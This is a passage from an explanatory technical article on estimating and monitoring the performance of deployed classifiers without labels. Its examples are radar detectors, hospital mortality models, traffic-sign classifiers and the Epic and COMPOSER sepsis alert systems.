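| Difference of confidences | Adds the fall in average confidence to the old error rate | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence (better version) | Share of outputs below a fixed confidence | 27.1 | 31.4 |
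| POT | Average cost of the best pairs | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | Share of expensive pairs | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The four older methods mostly underestimated the error rate, and by more as the true rate rose, so they were least reliable when the detector most needed retraining. Because of the equal weighting, though, 27 points does not represent the error in a typical hour.

The comparison is also uneven because POT and TPOT use the share of targets and the older methods do not. With only two classes, that share is very informative. If all the errors are false alarms, the error rate is the reported share of targets minus the true share, which is 90% − 50% = 40% in the example. The baselines did not include this subtraction, so it is unclear how much the matching improves on it.

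Outside the experiment, the share of targets changes whenever ships arrive or leave. If a fishing fleet arrives and nine of the ten cells really contain boats, the detector in the example makes no errors, but POT still estimates an error rate of 41%. Zang and colleagues report no test in which the share changed. POT can also miss errors that cancel out. If the network mistakes two wave crests for targets and two targets for waves, the reported share stays at 50%. With 95% confidence throughout, POT estimates an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 40%. The team acknowledges that the method may not detect such exchanges and plans to test more cases in which the error rate rises but the class shares stay the same.

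### From four probabilities to a count of missed targets

An overall error rate doesn't distinguish missed targets from false alarms. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) does. It is part of the NannyML monitoring software, and two of the four researchers who set out its theory work for the company of that name. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, start from a calibrated score s_i, the probability that cell i contains a target. If the detector reports a target whenever s_i is at least t, the expected counts are:

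- targets found: TP = Σ s_i over cells with s_i ≥ t
- false alarms: FP = Σ (1 − s_i) over cells with s_i ≥ t
- missed targets: FN = Σ s_i over cells with s_i < t
- clutter correctly ignored: TN = Σ (1 − s_i) over cells with s_i < t

Take four cells with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5. The detector reports the first three. It can expect to find 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 targets, raise 0.6 false alarms, miss 0.4 targets and correctly ignore 0.6 cells of clutter. This gives

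- accuracy = (2.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75
- precision, the share of reports that are real = 2.4/3 = 0.80
- recall, the share of targets found = 2.4/(2.4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.86

The recall figure is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The exact calculation, which works through all 16 possible outcomes, gives about 0.87. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, the two methods already differed by less than 0.001 on average in batches of 100. They recommend the exact calculation for small batches, since it also gives a confidence interval. For four cells that interval is very wide. The expected accuracy is 75%, but there is a 30% chance that all four answers are right.

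All of this depends on calibration. Suppose 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 are still the true probabilities, but an overconfident detector outputs 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10.

| | True expected value | Estimate from overconfident scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Missed targets | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Recall | 0.86 | 0.97 |

All three estimates are too favourable, and the number of missed targets is too low by a factor of four.

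Kivimäki and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They tested CBPE on eight datasets of ordinary records, in batches of 500. When the new cases came from the same population as the old ones, the accuracy estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. In one dataset, from an online tutoring system, the population changed and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 59%, but the estimate was still about 90%.

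Engineers can recalibrate the scores whenever new labels arrive. But a correction fitted to one period's labels may fail after the inputs shift, according to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the same calculation to safety classifiers. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) presents a variant that adapts the calibration to the new inputs under covariate shift.

### Thresholds and weights

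Average thresholded confidence (ATC) doesn't treat scores as probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold t on labelled validation data and then apply it to new data:

share of validation cases with confidence below t = validation error rate

estimated error rate = share of new cases with confidence below t

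Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of validation cases, and 10% of its confidence scores are below 0.72. If 25% of its scores on new data are below 0.72, average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates the error rate at 25%. This estimate is accurate as long as the share of scores below the threshold still matches the share of errors, even if a score of 0.72 means a 50% chance of being right. In Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did much worse on the radar data, where detectors often stayed confident while making errors.

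Importance weighting goes back to the old labelled cases and gives more weight to those that have become more common. With n old cases, the estimate is

E = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) × [1 if the model was wrong on case i, otherwise 0]

where w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

For example, a detector might be wrong on 2% of cells in calm water and 12% in rough water. If 80% of the old cells were calm, its old error rate was 4%. If 30% of the new cells are calm, each old calm cell gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 and each old rough cell 0.7/0.2, and the estimated error rate rises to 9%.

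This method assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, so that the detector still makes errors 12% of the time in rough water, and that the old data include every condition that now occurs. If the old data contain no storms, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Under label shift, the weights are p_new(y)/p_old(y) instead, and the method requires an estimate of how common each class now is.

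Estimating p_new(x)/p_old(x) is hard when x has many dimensions. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating this ratio. They weight the old data to match selected statistics of the new data, such as the share of cases in each tenth of every feature's range, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. On several kinds of shift in tabular data, their error estimates were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. They note that reweighting can't be expected to work unless a single model could do well on both the old and the new data.

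No method for estimating accuracy without labels is best overall. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that plain average confidence often beat more complex methods under simulated covariate shift, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. Other methods measure how often two models disagree, so they miss the errors that both models make.

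### Two worlds with the same echoes

No method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a radar records 1,000 new cells and the detector reports targets in 300 of them. The other 700 are open water. In world A, all 300 are small boats, so the detector makes no errors. In world B, the 300 are wave crests whose echoes are identical to those of the boats, so the detector's error rate is 30%.

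A label-free method receives the same detector, old labelled data and new echoes in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate E. The estimate is off by |E − 0| in world A and by |E − 0.3| in world B. These errors add up to at least 0.3, so the estimate is wrong by at least 15 percentage points in at least one of the worlds.

Recording more echoes doesn't help, because they are the same in both worlds. Looking inside the network doesn't help either, because its internal numbers depend only on the echoes. A method that uses randomness will, on average, give the same results in both worlds. An engineer could tell the worlds apart with a few human labels, but without them can only assume that one of the worlds is not the real one. Garg and colleagues prove the general result that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions, the old data and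 the new inputs together leave exactly one possible p(y | x).

The same problem can arise in a less contrived case than identical boats and waves. Suppose half the cells originally contained targets, and 90% of the targets but only 30% of the clutter cells gave a strong echo. A detector that reports every strong echo then has an error rate of 20%. Later, the share of strong echoes falls from 60% to 36%. One explanation is label shift, with only 10% of cells now containing targets. The error rate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. Another is covariate shift, in which a strong echo is still a target 75% of the time and a weak one 12.5% of the time. The error rate is then 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%. Both explanations fit the echoes equally well, so the echoes alone can't establish whether the error rate has risen or fallen.

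An operator may know something that favours one explanation, such as a port closure that has kept ships away. The estimate is then no more reliable than that knowledge.

### When dangerous cases are rare

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy may not show whether the detector finds targets. If 10 of 10,000 cells contain targets, a detector that never reports a target is 99.9% accurate. The expected counts from CBPE give more informative measures.

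| Metric | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP/(TP + FN) | Share of dangerous cases found |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real |
| Specificity | TN/(TN + FP) | Share of harmless cases correctly ignored |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity)/2 | Average performance on the two classes |
| F1 score | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | Balance of precision and recall |

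Recall matters most when a miss can kill someone, but it is hard to estimate because the missed targets are among thousands of cells with very low scores. Suppose the detector reports 20 cells, of which 10 are expected to be targets, and the other 9,980 have an average score of 0.001. The expected number of missed targets is then about 10, so the estimated recall is 50%. If the true frequency of targets among those 9,980 cells is 0.0001, the detector misses only about one target and its recall is 91%. The same error of 0.0009 in the average score changes the accuracy estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Checking scores this low requires labeling tens of thousands of cells that look empty.

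Estimates of recall are even less certain in small batches. Of the datasets Kivimäki and colleagues used, the one with the fewest positive cases had about 17 in a batch of 500. Two standard deviations of the error in estimated recall came to 18 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for accuracy. An accurate F1 estimate can also hide errors in precision and recall. In data on high blood pressure from a changed population, the precision estimate was off by 11 points and the recall estimate by 6, but the two errors cancelled and the F1 estimate was almost exactly right.

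*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on three public chest X-ray collections. Its version of ATC uses separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions, so it gives all four counts. This version performed best overall on images from other hospitals. CBPE estimated precision and F1 very poorly, probably because the models were poorly calibrated, and standard recalibration did not clearly help.

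In a further test, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. All the methods got worse as the share moved away from its starting value of 38%. This is a serious weakness for a hospital, where the frequency of a disease can change with the season. The researchers recommend testing for shift alongside the estimates.

Class imbalance also distorts calibration. Models trained mostly on harmless cases often mistake dangerous cases for harmless ones but seldom do the reverse. They tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. Suppose a skin-cancer model calls 900 photographs benign with 97% confidence and 100 malignant with 80% confidence, and it is right about 96% of the first group and 89% of the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 95.3%, so it seems well calibrated. But at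 97% confidence we would expect 27 missed cancers among the 900 photographs it called benign, and there are actually 36.

MOVAL, a tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, corrects each predicted class separately. One version divides the network's raw scores z by a number T_j before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For each predicted class j, it chooses T_j so that

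average confidence of validation cases predicted as j = share of those cases that are correct

The confidence falls as T_j increases. Other versions give each class its own ATC threshold or its own amount to subtract from the confidence. MOVAL can also average several kinds of confidence score.

Li and colleagues tested the class-specific versions on two sets of everyday photographs that they had made unbalanced and on skin photographs from seven outside collections. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

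| Estimated metric | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| F1 score | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| AUROC | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The gains are largest for the metrics that matter most when classes are unbalanced, but the errors are still large. With an average error of 15 points, the true sensitivity could easily be 65% when the estimate is 80%. Separate corrections also need enough validation cases in every class, and a rare disease may have only a few. MOVAL can let similar-sized classes share a correction, which reduces the need for labels but brings back some of the problem that separate corrections were meant to solve. The team also used MOVAL to estimate how accurately other models outline brain lesions, prostates and hearts in MRI scans, where most pixels are background, and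 reports that it cut the estimation error by more than half.

### A changed population or a data fault

A model's inputs can change because the world has changed or because the equipment records it differently. If a radar's echoes become weaker, the sea may be calmer or the receiver may be failing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. The stakes are low, but the true outcomes are known, so the researchers could measure how wrong each estimate was.

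They created three situations. The first had a larger share of customers who rarely listened to music. In the second, a simulated database fault replaced the recorded activity of half the customers with zeros. The third combined the two. They then estimated the model's F1 score by importance weighting and by a form of optimal transport. Unlike POT, this form matches new inputs to old labelled ones, assuming that the records have changed but the customers have not. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

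| Situation | Assume nothing changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the kind of change it was built for, but for the other kind it was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Importance weighting failed after the database fault because it treated active customers with false zeros as inactive, and inactive customers are more likely to cancel. Both methods were also worse than assuming no change when the two changes happened together.

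Leest and colleagues address this by finding out from the data pipeline which faults have occurred, recreating those faults in the old labelled data, and reweighting that data to match the new population. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. It also lets engineers estimate how much performance they would regain by repairing a particular fault, which can help them choose what to fix first. But the pipeline has to record the fault. If a radar receiver gradually loses sensitivity and nothing logs it, the method will treat the weaker echoes as a sign of a calmer sea.

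## Predicting deaths on hospital wards: raising an alarm only when drift does harm

A hospital may not need an estimate of a model's error rate if it can tell when the rate has risen. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a monitor meant to raise an alarm when drift makes a model worse and to ignore harmless drift. The paper's most realistic test uses a model that predicts which patients on general medicine wards will die within 14 days.

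The ward data come from GEMINI, a collection of records on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Each record has 900 features, including age, diagnosis codes, and the laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. In most six-month periods, between 3% and 4.5% of patients died within 14 days. The hospital learns each outcome after two weeks, so an alarm that doesn't need labels can warn staff at most two weeks earlier than one that does.

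### Why disagreement can reveal errors

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Suppose all the training patients are under 52. One model might predict that the risk of death keeps rising with age, and another might not use age at all. Both could do well on the training patients and still predict different risks for an 88-year-old.

When two models disagree about whether a patient will die, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of patients, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of patients. That model may not be the one the hospital uses, and both models can be wrong when they agree.

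Detectron, an earlier monitor, deliberately trains models to disagree. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, take a small batch of new inputs and train a new model g to give correct answers on the old data while contradicting the deployed model f on the batch. Apart from a constant factor, training minimises

Σ_old (penalty if g(x) is wrong) + λ Σ_new (penalty if g(x) agrees with f(x))

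They set λ to 1/(batch size + 1), so that contradicting f on the whole batch is worth less than one more correct answer on the old data. Detectron repeats the training with a batch of familiar inputs. If the models contradict f more easily on the new batch than on the familiar one, the old data probably do not determine the right answers for the new batch. However, the hospital must keep the training data available and train new models for every batch.

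### D3M's three stages

D3M draws its alternatives at random instead of training them.

1. **Train.** The network's last layer gives a bell curve of possible raw scores for each class, instead of a single score. The deployed model's answer for patient i, written ȳ_i, is the most probable class after averaging over these curves.
2. **Calibrate.** The program takes m held-out patients from the familiar population and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set k, it draws raw scores from the curves, turns them into probabilities and picks each answer ŷ_i at random according to those probabilities. It then calculates

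   D_k = (number of patients with ŷ_i ≠ ȳ_i) / m

   φ = the largest D_k

It does this for 1,000 random batches and stores the values of φ.
3. **Deploy.** The program calculates φ for m new patients and raises an alarm if φ reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored values.

Suppose there are only three alternatives, and in a batch of ten patients they disagree with the deployed model on one, three and two patients. The disagreement rates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so φ is the highest of these, 0.3. If the 95% quantile of the stored values is 0.5, there is no alarm. If the highest disagreement in a later batch of ten is on six patients, φ is 0.6 and there is an alarm. With α at 5%, about one familiar batch in 20 should cause a false alarm.

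### Three harmful shifts

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on public datasets with shifts they knew were harmful. They trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and applied it to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California, where its accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. A classifier of everyday photographs lost 13 points on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new pictures chosen to resemble the original set. A model for detecting cancer in lymph-node slides lost 5 points at a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed.

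The table shows how often each monitor detected the shift, with α at 10%. One of the two drift tests uses a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, and the other uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a learned kernel.

| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron | Old-or-new classifier | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% | 12% |
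| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% | 24% |
| | 20 | 45% | 54% | 4% | 10% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% | 5% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% | 42% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% | 59% | 62% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% | 69% |

Both disagreement methods did far better than the drift tests on the photographs, where the old and new pictures look much alike. Detectron was usually somewhat better than D3M, but on the tissue slides its calibration took about 15 times as much computation. Since every shift here was harmful, a test that reacts to any change could have scored 100%.

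Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. For heart disease with 50 patients per batch, the detection rate averaged 69% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. One run can therefore produce a monitor that catches nearly every bad batch, while another produces one that misses most of them. With 200 inputs per batch, the average detection rate was at least 99% on all three datasets, with almost no variation between runs.

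These rates are probably optimistic. The team chose D3M's settings partly by how often D3M detected the known shift, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital can discard a run that gives too many false alarms, but it can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet. One of D3M's settings, the temperature, divides the raw scores, so a higher temperature makes the drawn answers more random. Raising it from 2 to 10 cut detection on the photographs from nearly 100% to 34%.

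### Drift on the wards

For the ward test, the team trained the model on patients admitted before 2018 and monitored it on half-yearly data up to 2021, in batches of 200. The patients, their laboratory values and their treatments changed over this period, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance barely changed. D3M seldom raised an alarm, while several tests that measure the distance between old and new data raised many.

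The team then created a harmful shift. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and added growing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died, to the test data. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and both D3M and the other methods detected this.

This is the best evidence that D3M can tell harmful drift from harmless drift, but the harmful drift was also the larger one. The harmless drift was a few years of natural change, while the harmful drift replaced young adults with people over 85. A less sensitive monitor could pass both tests, and so might an ordinary drift test with a higher threshold. The photographs show that D3M can detect a subtle shift that does harm. The experiments don't include a large shift that does no harm, which would be a more telling test.

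### What the drawn answers measure

Most of D3M's disagreement comes from picking the answers at random. When the researchers used each alternative's most probable answer instead, the largest disagreement rate was about 5% on both familiar and harmful batches, and D3M could hardly tell the two apart. With random answers, the largest rate was 30% to 50% on familiar batches and typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher on harmful ones.

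The formulas imply that D3M is close to a monitor of average confidence. Suppose the deployed model gives a patient a 30% chance of dying. Its answer is "survive", and at a temperature of 1, the setting for the ward data, 30% of the drawn answers will be "die". The average disagreement rate is therefore one minus the model's average confidence. The maximum disagreement rate over 5,000 draws is higher but rises and falls with the average. For 200 patients, the maximum is typically about 19% if each has a 10% chance of a contradictory answer, and about 25% if each has a 15% chance.

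Average confidence badly underestimated the errors of the radar detectors, which were often confident and wrong. D3M only requires confidence to fall when errors increase, not to match the error rate. But D3M will probably also fail to detect when a model gets worse while staying confident.

The random answers also mean the alternatives are not really plausible models. On the heart data, the alternatives that disagreed most were right for 65% of the training patients, while the deployed model was right for 76% of held-out patients. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to a miscalibrated balance, which distorts the old and new measurements equally. They acknowledge that using such alternatives may cause more misses. A network with probabilistic weights in every layer gave more varied alternatives without random answers, but each calibration batch of heart patients took about 17 minutes instead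 of one second.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs concern an idealised D3M that can search all the models that fit the old data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They cover only covariate shift and questions with two possible answers. They also assume that the input fully determines the correct answer. This is not true of deaths on a ward, where one of two patients with identical records may die and the other survive.

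Under these assumptions, a rise in errors implies a rise in disagreement. If the search includes the rule that gives the correct answers, that rule is one of the models that fit the old data, and its answers differ from the deployed model's exactly where the deployed model is wrong.

A rise in disagreement does not prove that the deployed model has got worse, because the alternatives may get worse on new patients while the deployed model stays right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition meant to rule this out. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the size of the shift (the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs) and ε is the deployed model's error rate before the shift. No actual shift can meet this condition, because two fixed models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, and the probability of that set can change by at most κ. The guarantee against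 false alarms is also limited to shifts on which no well-fitting alternative disagrees with the deployed model more than before.

### When every model is wrong

Suppose every past patient with dangerously low sodium also had low blood pressure. The network learns to use blood pressure, and its internal features lose the information about sodium. The ward then begins to admit patients with low sodium and normal blood pressure. In a batch of 200 patients, 50 are like this, and 20 of those 50 die.

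These 50 patients look like healthy ones in the features that reach the last layer. The deployed model and the alternatives all give them a high chance of survival, so φ stays at its usual level and 20 additional errors, 10% of the batch, go unnoticed. This is pure covariate shift, because the relation between the full record and the outcome hasn't changed. D3M can miss it because its alternatives differ only in the last layer. Detectron might catch it, since a newly trained model could use sodium instead of blood pressure, fit the old patients equally well and disagree with the deployed model on the new ones.

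Detectron also fails if a new infection produces the same readings as a milder one but kills more people. Every model receives the same inputs as before, as in the radar section's example of two different worlds that return identical echoes. Ginsberg and colleagues accept that covariate shift is the only kind of shift a monitor can identify without labels.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports some success in detecting false agreement between probes (small classifiers). A score that needs no labels reached an AUROC of 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with another, where 0.5 is chance. The score would not be able to identify the sodium patients if the probes used features that no longer distinguish those patients from healthy people.

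### Training a monitor on degraded images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), from the universities of York and Oxford, instead train a monitor in advance on examples of harmful conditions. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, they demonstrate this on a classifier of speed-limit signs that is right on 98% of clear images.

They began by choosing conditions likely to cause errors, here haze and blur. To add haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

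x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With ε at 0.4, two grey tones 150 levels apart end up 90 apart. Blurring replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Five strengths of each effect gave 25 combinations. Applying them all to 4,110 images produced 102,750 images.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 sets and labelled the whole set by the result. Accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving (15 sets), 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed (7 sets), and less than 40% meant stopping or handing over to a person (3 sets). They trained a second network to recognise these three levels from a single image. It was right 92% of the time, while a monitor that always output "normal" would have been right 60%.

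The monitor learns to recognise bad conditions rather than errors. Every image in a set with 72% accuracy is labelled "normal", including the 28% that the classifier misreads. The 92% also comes from images degraded with the same formulas as the training images. Because the team shuffled the images before splitting them, most test images probably had other versions of the same photograph in the training data.

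It is unclear whether artificial haze resembles real haze. Uniform haze is a fair approximation for a small picture of one sign, because all of the sign is at about the same distance, but raindrops, dirt and glare affect only parts of an image. Vardal and colleagues looked at their images and reduced the strongest effects to avoid unrealistic ones, but they did not test the monitor on real bad weather. They say the approach still needs to be validated on more realistic examples.

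They would like to try the method on patient records, where the original label may no longer be correct after the data are changed. Adding haze to an image of a 50 km/h sign doesn't change the correct label, but if an engineer lowers the sodium value in a survivor's record, nobody knows whether a patient with that value would have survived. Simulating the causes behind the data can address this by letting the outcome change with the inputs, but the result then depends on whether the simulated causes are right. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses this approach to look for weaknesses before a model goes into use. In its test with 22 features, alerts based on the inputs appeared even before the drift began and were unrelated to the drift's size.

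### Testing continuously

As with the repeated drift tests on X-rays, false alarms accumulate if a hospital runs D3M every week. A sequential test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed one for models whose errors become known. It raises an alarm when

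L_t > U_0 + tolerance

where U_0 is an upper limit on the model's old error rate and L_t is a lower limit on its average error rate since monitoring began. L_t allows for repeated checking. If a model was wrong on 5% of 2,000 old cases, a standard formula puts U_0 at 7.7%. With a tolerance of 2 points, L_t must exceed 9.7%.

The test averages over the whole monitoring period, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 5,000 patients and then jumps to 15%. The average takes about 4,400 more patients to reach 9.7%, before any allowance for chance.

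Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the test to cases without labels. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors and use it only to flag cases where the error is probably large. On old labelled data, they choose the threshold so that at most about 20% of the flagged cases are really fine. In use, they calculate

share of cases with large errors ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged in the old data

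For example, the second model might have flagged 10% of old cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 25%, at least 23% of cases have large errors, and the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough data to rule out chance. This calculation assumes that wrongly flagged cases have not become more common. If the second model flags everyone over 85 and the first model handles these patients well, a ward that starts admitting more of them will get a false alarm.

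They tested the method on US census data, using models trained on one state's 2014 records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they applied the models to other states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, though the team counted even the smallest increase in error as harmful. It detected them on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The original test, simply given predicted errors, detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

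### Adding a few true labels

A follow-up from 2026 gives up the attempt to do without labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that the assumptions behind label-free tests are difficult to validate. Their method lets another model supply artificial labels for most cases and uses a few true labels to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

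error rate = E_artificial(unlabelled cases) + [E_true(labelled cases) − E_artificial(labelled cases)]

Suppose the artificial labels imply an error rate of 6% on 1,000 unlabelled patients. On 100 other patients with known outcomes, the artificial labels imply 5%, but the true rate is 11%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (11% − 5%) = 12%. Inaccurate artificial labels make this estimate less precise but do not bias it. The sequential test built on it limits false alarms for any kind of shift, including concept drift, as long as the labelled patients are a random sample of the current ones. On a ward where outcomes take 14 days to become known, the labelled patients always date from two weeks earlier.

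## Hospital sepsis alerts: late labels and alarms that change the outcome

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the body's organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so many hospitals use models that scan patient records and alert staff to early signs. As with deaths on the wards, the hospital learns the outcome later. But a sepsis alert is meant to change that outcome, and the diagnosis depends partly on which tests and drugs doctors order. Two systems in use in the United States have faced these problems. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, supplies the Epic Sepsis Model to hundreds of hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) built the other, COMPOSER, and run it in their own emergency departments.

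### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's model, released in 2018, added up weighted items from the patient's record and produced a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63.

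The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases the model caught.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from a health-policy institute at the university, attributes the gap to Epic's labels. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is little help with the cases they overlook. The Michigan team discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic replied, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that doctors and nurses should use a higher threshold to reduce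 false alarms. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

Sepsis alerts increased when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the study cannot show how many of the additional alerts were correct.

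Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. A simple check on the model's outputs might have shown sooner that the share of patients with alerts had risen. In the second week after the first case, 10.6% of patients across the 24 hospitals had an alert, compared with an average of 9.0% in the eight weeks before. That is more than three standard deviations above the usual weekly value. The number of alerts that week, 911 a day, was ordinary, so a monitor that counted alerts without dividing by the number of patients would have missed the rise.

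### The revised model

Both studies describe a version that Epic has since revised. Version 2, released in 2022, uses decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

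Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far too many alerts or far too few. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

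The 60% figure excludes the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and without a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. If the excluded patients count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

### How COMPOSER declines to answer

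COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours from vital signs, blood tests, age, other illnesses and medication. Before it does so, it checks whether the patient resembles those it learned from. The runway researchers used conformal prediction to enlarge an answer, but Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, use it to withhold one:

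1. A network compresses the patient's current record into a list of numbers, h.
2. The program compares h with two stored sets of M examples each, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way.
3. Within each set, the program measures how atypical every example is, including the new one, by adding up its similarities to the others and reversing the sign: η_i = −Σ cos(h_i, h_j).
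4. It then calculates p = (number of stored examples with η_i ≥ η_new) / M.
5. If p is above 0.05 for either set, the model gives a risk score. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate".

For example, each set might contain 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 12 non-septic examples are at least as atypical as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.012, and the model gives no score. If 80 septic examples are at least as atypical instead, the p-value for that set is 0.08 and the model gives a score.

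In theory, a threshold of 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of patients from the same population as a stored set. In tests on records from UCSD and Emory, the model rejected roughly 20% of the hourly records of non-septic patients and 8% of those of septic patients. This is probably because the researchers chose stored examples with few missing values and low prediction errors, so ordinary patients with patchy records look atypical. The check is therefore closer to a detector of probable errors than to a pure test for unfamiliar patients.

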